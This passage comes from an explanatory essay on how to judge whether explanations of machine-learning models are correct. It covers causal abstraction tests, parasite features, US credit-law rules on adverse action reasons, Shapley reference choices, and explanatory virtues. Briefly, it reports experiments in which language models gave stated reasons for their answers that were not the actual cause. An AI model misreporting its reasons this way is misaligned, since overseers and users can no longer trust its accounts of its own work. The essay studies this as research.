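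The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to randomised copies of the network. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the explanation's score on the trained network, and $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$ the scores that the method reaches on $B$ randomised copies. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is $1/21$, or about 0.048. For the network that adds three numbers, an accuracy of 0.94 would mean little if the same search reached 0.95 on several random copies.

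In BERT, an early language model, probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. The test separates what the model computes from what was already in its input, so the other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since the words themselves carry much of it and random layers pass it on.

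Some explanations pass a comparison with random layers. Probes on the small language model Pythia-160m predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Before any layer had processed them, the model's word representations accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 percent. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, which suggests that they add to the spatial information.

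Researchers can also randomise only one block of layers or shuffle the labels, and each tests the result against a different alternative. Passing such a test shows that the result depends on what the model learned, but not that the explanation is the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls correcting for random networks "a low bar".

### Several abstractions of one network

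Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect alignments in one XOR network, all of which passed interchange interventions. In further experiments, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 3,700 in networks with five.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't always leave only one candidate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which a network copies its input $X$ to two units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only $A$ gives the right output for every input, and so does a circuit with only $B$. The two circuits are equally simple, and swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged.

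An intervention settles this case. If $X$ is 0 and someone sets $A$ to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 likewise refutes the circuit with only $A$, which leaves the circuit with both units. More generally, if some allowed explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that do so. This is a good reason to prefer interchange interventions to simple deletions. But the alignments in the XOR networks passed tests with interchange interventions, and in a large network nobody knows in advance which further interventions would distinguish the candidates.

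Méloux and colleagues compare such rival explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. A claim that one algorithm is the true one needs evidence that singles it out. Until there is such evidence, an accurate report includes every explanation that fits.

### Maps that make any algorithm fit

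The maps cause a deeper problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any reversible map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, at least for the interchange interventions that people use in practice. The proof assumes that

- the possible inputs can be counted, as all finite texts can;
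- no two inputs give the same activation at any layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps;
- the network gives the right outputs.

The network that adds three numbers shows why this is possible. One odd algorithm for the same task first computes $d = a - b$ and then outputs $d + 2b + c$. Since each input gives a different activation, the activation identifies the input, and an unrestricted map can look up the matching value of $d$. When a researcher inserts a new value of $d$, the map can translate the result back into an activation that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. The map produces this agreement, so it is not evidence about how the network works.

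The experiments show that training can find such maps. In one task, a language model has to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for this task on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Flexible maps reached perfect accuracy on models of every size with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models that were too small to do the task. On a simpler yes-or-no task, flexible maps reached over 80 percent accuracy on a small network with random weights.

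Testing on new inputs is one defence, because a lookup table fitted to some inputs should be useless for others. The maps failed when the test sentences used different names from those in training. The new inputs must differ enough from the training inputs, though, because the same maps did well on unseen sentences that reused names from training.

Another defence is to restrict the maps. With linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and it rose roughly as the model learned the task. This seems the right pattern for an explanation of something learned, but Sutter and colleagues concede that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. There is evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which linear maps would miss.

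In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the problem to an old philosophical debate about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Early accounts required only that some mapping exist from the system's states to the computation's states, and "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too lenient. Geiger et al. hold that which mappings to admit is best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

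### A misleading fit with a linear map

A linear map can mislead even if it works for every possible input. Suppose a network computes the total $t = a + b + c$ in a single step and copies it to the output. Another unit in the same layer holds $c$ but affects nothing. A researcher who defines $s = t - c$ will find that $s$ always equals $a + b$ and that the output always equals $s + c$.

The network then passes the interchange test. On $(1, 2, 3)$ the layer holds $t = 6$ and $c = 3$, and on $(4, 5, 6)$ it holds $t = 15$ and $c = 6$, so $s = 15 - 6 = 9$. Inserting $s = 9$ while keeping $c = 3$ changes $t$ to 12, and the network outputs 12, as the two-step explanation predicts. Testing on new inputs doesn't expose the problem. Comparing the network with random copies doesn't either, because the copies don't output the total.

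Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a logic circuit with the same property. It compares one pair of inputs but computes the final answer directly from all four, and a change of variables turns it into a circuit that compares both pairs first. By their definition, any reversible change of variables preserves the results of the corresponding interventions, so both descriptions are exact. One could therefore argue that the adding network computes $a + b$ under another description. But the two-step explanation would mislead an engineer who took it to mean that the unit holding $c$ contributes to the output. The engineer would expect raising that unit alone by 1 to change the output from 6 to 7, but the output stays at 6.

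Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call a fit of this kind a parasite feature. It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They imagine adding a unit to an English language model that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman but affects nothing. A map that combines this unit with the direction controlling singular and plural verbs can make gender appear to decide between "is" and "are".

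They also found parasite features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching behaviour under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Changing each unit separately exposes the fault in the adding network, but in a real network it is hard even to define when two directions operate independently.

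### Whether the standard covers text

An attribution or a surrogate comes with variables and a rule, but a sentence has to be translated into them. For example, one reader might translate "The professor's opinion made B more plausible" into a model in which the endorsement affects the answer. Another might add a variable for how plausible B seems, which the endorsement raises and which affects the answer. If no activation behaves like the extra variable, an experiment could support the first model and refute the second. The sentence might then be false, or the second reader might have read too much into it. Causal abstraction provides a way to test either model, but not to determine which one the sentence expresses.

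One advantage of text over activations is that its words already have meanings. If a trace gives the longest side of a triangle as 13 cm, the value of that variable is 13, and a researcher isn't free to choose another map. For text that people read as an explanation, only the ordinary meaning should count. Otherwise, a map that subtracts 10 would make the notepad with 11, 13 and 16 a perfect causal abstraction of its program, even though the notepad misleads anyone who reads it.

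A researcher testing a trace also has to choose which part of the processing the variable corresponds to. Changing a written 13 to 14 tests whether later steps use the text, while inserting an activation from a run with another triangle tests whether the model uses a length it represents internally. A trace could pass one test and fail the other, so the claim "the model used the length 13" is ambiguous until it specifies whether the length is the one in the text or the one represented internally.

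Some experiments avoid the translation by comparing activations instead of words. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer questions both directly and after a trace. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the features active at the answer in each run. In the direct run, removing the features active in both runs lowered the answer's probability much more than removing the same number of features active in only one.

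The amount of overlap did not predict this effect well. When overlap was above its median, the effect was above its own median only 54 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by chance. Some of the shared features that mattered to the answer never appeared in the text of the trace.

These results are evidence that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after the trace. They don't test its content, because the measure never uses the meaning of the sentences in the trace. A trace about an irrelevant subject could score well if the same features were active just before the answer.

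Some statements in a text, such as claims about what the prompt contains, need no causal model. Others are too vague to translate into one. For example, nobody can test "I considered the options carefully" until someone specifies what the AI would have done differently if it had been careless.

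## How purpose and audience bear on correctness

An experiment can test an explanation only after someone decides what the explanation claims, and people with different purposes may interpret the same explanation differently. Correctness might then depend on purpose and audience, or these people might be asking different questions about the same model.

### Facts about the model and the purposes of readers

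On one view, whether an explanation is correct depends only on facts about the model. If a lender's model never uses an applicant's housing, then "we refused you because you rent" is false, even if the applicant finds it helpful. This view also guards against abuse. People who give explanations usually have their own interests, and if a purpose could make an explanation correct, they could look for a purpose that justifies the explanation they want to give. Shanklin and colleagues cite a warning from legal research that when explanations are ambiguous, providers can select ones that are hard to contest.

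Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give a strict version of this view for mechanistic interpretability. They call an explanation valid if it meets four conditions, none of which involves a reader: it concerns the network itself rather than how a program samples from its outputs, refers to real entities inside the network, traces a continuous chain of causes, and makes falsifiable predictions.

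On the other view, purpose and audience help determine what an explanation must get right. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe an attribution that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram. A radiologist who has already found the lesion learns nothing from it about risk factors, the diagnosis or what to do next. They therefore call an explanation complete if it covers enough of the model's behaviour for its intended use, which nobody can judge from the model alone.

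The best argument for this second view is that rival explanations often answer different questions, so we can't use facts about the model to choose between them. The lender's model, for example, refuses applicants whose income minus yearly debt payments is below 15,000. Suppose it refuses someone with an income of 26,000 and debt payments of 12,000, and three people want to know why.

| Who asks | Question | Answer |
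|---|---|---|
| the applicant | What is the smallest change that would reverse the refusal? | 1,000 more in income or 1,000 less in debt payments |
| a developer | Which inputs can affect the decision? | income and debt payments |
| a regulator | Would the model approve the same applicant as a home owner? | no |

The applicant's purpose makes the first question the important one, but it does not change the figure of 1,000. In the average error $L_\mu(e)$, purpose helps determine the questions $\mu$ and the measure of error $D$, while the model determines every answer $q(\mathfrak{C})$. Someone who holds that only the model matters can still agree that people choose what to ask about it, and someone who starts from purposes can accept that no purpose changes the figure to 3,000.

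Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions also limit which questions an explanation can answer. The score of 0.60 for the professor's line in the planet prompt depends partly on random draws and doesn't describe a chain of causes, so it isn't a valid explanation by their standard, although it is true. Their restriction makes sense for someone who wants a scientific understanding of the network, but a user who wants to know how often a hint will mislead the model needs the score.

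Purpose can also determine how much error is acceptable, as it does for idealisations, though the error remains an error. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that faithfulness may be unnecessary when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

The two views still differ over cases in which a purpose fails to pick out one question. American credit law provides such a case.

### The reasons a lender must give

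The U.S. Code (2021) gives applicants a right to a statement of reasons when a lender takes adverse action against them, such as refusing a loan. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, requires the statement to be specific and give the principal reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, an official interpretation, requires a lender's stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose the real factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness, and may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* adds that ticking the closest item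 on a standard form is not enough. If a lender considers only references from banks, the notice should give "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references".

Adverse action notices under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act have two purposes. One is to deter discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues cite the legislative history for the idea that lenders are less likely to discriminate if they must explain their decisions. The other is to help applicants. According to a passage from that history in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, people should benefit from learning, for example, that they were denied credit because they had recently changed jobs or already had too many debts.

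The CFPB changed Regulation B in 2026 but left these duties in place. The changes took effect on July 21, 2026, and concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes, according to the US Government Accountability Office's review *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes the same changes, including the removal of a test that had allowed people to challenge practices for their unequal effects. Shanklin and colleagues note that the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic remains, and that discouraging such treatment is the main way notices are supposed to reduce discrimination. They also report that the CFPB withdrew its guidance on notices for complex algorithms in 2025, but that the withdrawal didn't affect the statute or the official interpretation.

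So under the law, whether an explanation is correct depends partly on what the model did. A notice that gives renting as the reason is wrong if the model never scored housing, whatever the notice's purpose. The word "principal" is harder to apply because it requires ranking the factors.

### The choice of a reference applicant

Shanklin and colleagues examine a ranking method that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later applied to patent. The method compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares. The factors it names depend on the choice of reference profile.

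The applicant has an income of 26,000 and debt payments of 12,000, which leaves 14,000. The lender's model only subtracts debt payments from income, so each factor's share is the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. The reference profiles in the table are invented.

| Reference profile | Share from income | Share from debts | Principal reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| well above the line: income 60,000, debts 5,000 | 34,000 | 7,000 | income |
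| typical of all applicants: income 24,000, debts 5,000 | −2,000 | 7,000 | debts |
| just above the line: income 21,000, debts 5,500 | −5,000 | 6,500 | debts |

Every number in the table is correct, but a notice that gives income as the principal reason would puzzle this applicant, who earns more than the typical applicant and more than people the lender barely approved.

The CFPB doesn't prescribe one method but gives two examples. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, either among applicants at or slightly above the passing score or among all applicants. One of its sample notices lists the reasons the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants", without specifying which other applicants.

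Shanklin and colleagues argue for an approved reference close to the passing score. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and one of the official examples uses such a comparison. Applicants who want to improve also need to know where they fell short of qualifying. The Wells Fargo method allows this choice, although the example given with it uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input. The argument is convincing, but only rules out a very rich reference. Many profiles lie just above the passing score, and they can still lead to different reasons.

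### Two factors that only matter together

Knowing an explanation's purpose helps less when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, the score is the log-odds of default, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a default probability $p$, so a higher score is worse for the applicant. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. The Shapley values split the 4 equally between short history and high utilisation.

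| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in the log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| high utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would therefore list delinquency and inquiries, and leave out the two factors whose correction would help most. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose log-odds are more than 6 above the reference. This applicant's are 9.5 above it. Correcting utilisation alone would lower that to 5.5, enough for approval, while correcting delinquency alone would lower it only to 6.5. If the utilisation figure were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

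Ranking factors instead by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in other cases, as Shanklin and colleagues show. If a model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this method attributes none of the penalty to either factor.

The alternative ranking has a weakness even in the original example. It would name credit history and utilisation, but correcting both lowers the log-odds by only 4, compared with 5.5 for delinquency and inquiries. The best pair to correct is utilisation and delinquency, which lowers them by 7. Even if everyone agrees that the notice should help the applicant, the right notice depends on whether the applicant can correct one factor or two. (It also depends on which factors a person can change at all, since nobody can lengthen a credit history overnight.)

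The regulation doesn't settle this. Its two example methods assume that each factor has its own points, which isn't true of a model in which two factors matter only together. The lender could avoid the problem here by giving all four reasons, since the CFPB considers a list unlikely to help only if it has more than four. With ten interacting factors, the lender would have to choose which ones to give.

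Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking for notices still has to justify that choice. The model determines both columns of the table, and neither is more accurate than the other. "Principal reason" has a definite meaning only after someone chooses a ranking rule, and the law and its purposes allow more than one. A lender can state its rule so that others can check whether it applied the rule correctly and argue about whether it should have chosen another.

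The law's two purposes can also conflict. A notice meant only to help applicants improve could leave out everything they can't change, including their race, but a notice meant to discourage discrimination must reveal race if the model used it.

### Whether models have reasons

Credit law calls the factors behind a refusal "reasons", but philosophers use the word in two senses. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, define a motivating reason as what moves the agent to act, from the agent's own perspective, whether it is a good reason or a bad one. A normative reason justifies an action. Suppose a model refuses a loan to a heavily indebted applicant solely because of the age of the applicant's car. A notice that cited the debts would be a false explanation of the refusal, even if the debts justified it, because they played no part in the model's decision.

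Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, reports that Zerilli and Baum et al. have explicitly defended the view that explanations of AI models give motivating reasons. One can argue for this view from how people explain decisions. When a loan officer cites an applicant's debts, the officer doesn't describe anything that happened in their brain, but we accept the explanation because the debts made a difference and would do so again in similar cases. An attribution or a reasoning trace can sometimes identify such a factor for a model, and it seems unfair to demand more from models than from people. Reasons also help people decide whether to follow a model's recommendation, because people can weigh them against other considerations.

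Graff argues that this view fails on both main accounts of what it is to explain an action by reasons:

1. On causal and dispositional accounts, an agent's reasons depend on states that cause the action or dispose the agent towards it. But having a motivating reason also involves a normative attitude, roughly that of taking something to count in favour of the action. It is unclear how the states of a black-box model could provide one.
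2. On interpretative accounts, the explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decider's own perspective. Whoever gives it must be able to answer further questions about why something counted in favour, and answer them accurately. The decider must also have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff holds that black-box models and the methods for explaining them don't meet these conditions.

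Graff concludes that we should treat the explanations as something other than reasons, such as causal explanations. Calling them reasons could create false expectations and lead people to rely on the models too much.

The argument is strong for attributions. A score of 0.60 for the professor's line doesn't explain why a professor's opinion should count. The argument is less clear for language models, because they can generate answers to such questions, often fluent but not necessarily accurate ones. In the experiments by Hao and colleagues, models that had left Einstein off a list usually gave a reason that wasn't the cause of the omission. But people also misreport their reasons, so occasional errors can't show that models have no reasons.

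"The professor's opinion was the model's reason for answering B" combines two claims that are best checked separately. The causal claim is that the opinion made B more likely, which can be tested by deleting the line that states the opinion. The other claim is that the model took the opinion to count in favour of B. Checking this requires a theory of what it is to take something to count in favour, and philosophers disagree about that. An explanation can make the causal claim without making the second.

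Credit law mostly requires an explanation to identify what caused the decision. The age of a car counts as a reason if the model scored it, even if nobody can see why it should matter. An employee who follows the model may honestly say, "I refused the loan because the score was too low", but that statement is not enough under Regulation B, which requires the factors behind the score.

### Justifying an output without explaining it

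Babic and colleagues agree that methods such as LIME and SHAP don't reveal motivating reasons, and think they provide normative reasons at most. Even this seems too generous, because a SHAP score measures how much an input moved the output from a baseline without testing whether it should have.

Babic and colleagues propose that people should ask whether a model's use is justifiable instead of asking for explanations. When a model allocates donated organs, one of the most relevant questions is whether the resulting distribution is morally acceptable, and knowing how the model computed each decision doesn't answer that. They compare this to a court of appeal, which looks for errors and asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover the judge's true motives. People also trust paracetamol, although nobody fully understands how it works. Babic and colleagues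 conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if they can't understand it.

One of their examples supports the opposite conclusion. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating organs that reduces the chances of patients who drive a red sports car. They are right that transparency doesn't make this system trustworthy, but it does let people find out about the red car rule. If the system were opaque, people would have to think of comparing patients by the colour of their cars to discover it.

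Justification and explanation therefore need separate standards. "The model lowered this patient's priority because of a red car" can be a correct explanation of an indefensible decision. Moral argument can show that the decision is wrong, but checking whether the explanation is correct requires evidence about the model.

### Problem statements as a standard

If an explanation's purpose determines which question it should answer, researchers could choose the question before they design a method. Haufe and colleagues propose this, asking for a formal statement of the problem an explanation should solve, and Moshkovitz and colleagues make a similar demand. The statement need not be purely mathematical, but it has to specify what is being explained and to whom.

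In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods, 44.1 percent said that not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation was a challenge, and 23.5 percent had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Respondents often chose a method because it was easy to use (52.9 percent) or popular (47.1 percent), and less often because rigorous research supported it (29.4 percent). The sample is small, but it suggests that many people use explanations without a standard that could show an explanation to be wrong.

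One objection is that deep learning itself advanced through methods that worked before anyone had a theory of them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could clearly measure progress by how much predictions improved. Explanation research has no such measure, so more methods would probably add to the confusion.

A good problem statement defines correctness. Their example is the counterfactual explanation, a minimal change to the input that would alter the prediction. For the refused applicant, "pay 1,000 less a year on your debts" is correct if that change reverses the decision and no smaller reduction in debt payments does. Anyone with access to the model can check both conditions.

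But requiring a problem statement doesn't determine which problem to state. The Shapley ranking of the four credit factors and the ranking by single corrections both have exact definitions. We can use these definitions to check whether someone calculated a ranking correctly, but not whether they should have used the other one. A formal requirement can also apply to something other than the model. For example, Haufe and colleagues' statistical association property suits claims about the world but not claims about how a model uses its inputs.

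### Simplicity and unification as evidence

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from a case in which two groups studied the same algorithmic task and published explanations that seemed valid but contradicted each other. To help researchers choose between such explanations, they collect explanatory virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science and give formulas for most of them.

Simplicity is one virtue, and it has three common measures: the number of entities an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank explanations differently. A related virtue is being hard to vary. If $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability of the observed data given the explanation $E$, and $k(E)$ is its complexity, then $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit raises

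$$\log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

For example, adding 50 exceptions to the rule "the lender refuses incomes below 20,000" would make it fit all 1,000 decisions but would also increase $k(E)$.

Unification is the ability to connect separate observations. For observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that researchers have already made, the corresponding quantity is co-explanation:

$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

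Unification is the average co-explanation over the data expected if $E$ were true. Suppose one explanation is that a model follows either every professor's hint or none, with equal probability, and a rival is that it follows each hint independently with probability 0.5. Under both, the model has a 0.5 probability of following any single hint. But the probability that it follows the hints in two questions is 0.5 under the first explanation and 0.25 under the rival. If it does follow both, co-explanation, using logarithms to base 2, is $\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 1$ for the first and $\log_2(0.25/0.25) = 0$ for the rival. Unification is also 1 for the first and 0 for the rival.

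The more unified explanation could still be false. If the rival explanation is true, the model will follow both hints a quarter of the time, and in those cases the unified explanation will look better despite being false. Asking more questions would reveal the error as soon as the model followed one hint and ignored another.

Preferring simpler explanations can mislead in the same way. If the renter rule matches every decision in a dataset, someone who prefers explanations with fewer entities would choose that one-input rule over the true account, which needs income, debts and a threshold.

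In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account, the definition of correctness is the earlier requirement that an explanation's predicted states match the network's activations at every layer. They don't claim that the virtues define correctness, since they define a virtue as a reliable indicator of truth, which assumes that truth is distinct from the virtues. Their conditions for a valid explanation don't define it either, because a false explanation can also refer to real parts of a network and make testable predictions.

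Researchers don't yet know whether simpler explanations of neural networks are more often true. They could study this with networks built to run a known algorithm, by checking how often the simplest of several well-fitting explanations is correct. How useful simplicity and unification are also depends on what else people can test. A lender can change an application and rerun its model, so it doesn't need to guess from simplicity. Nobody can try every intervention on a large language model, so simplicity and unification may be the best available guide to which explanation to test next.
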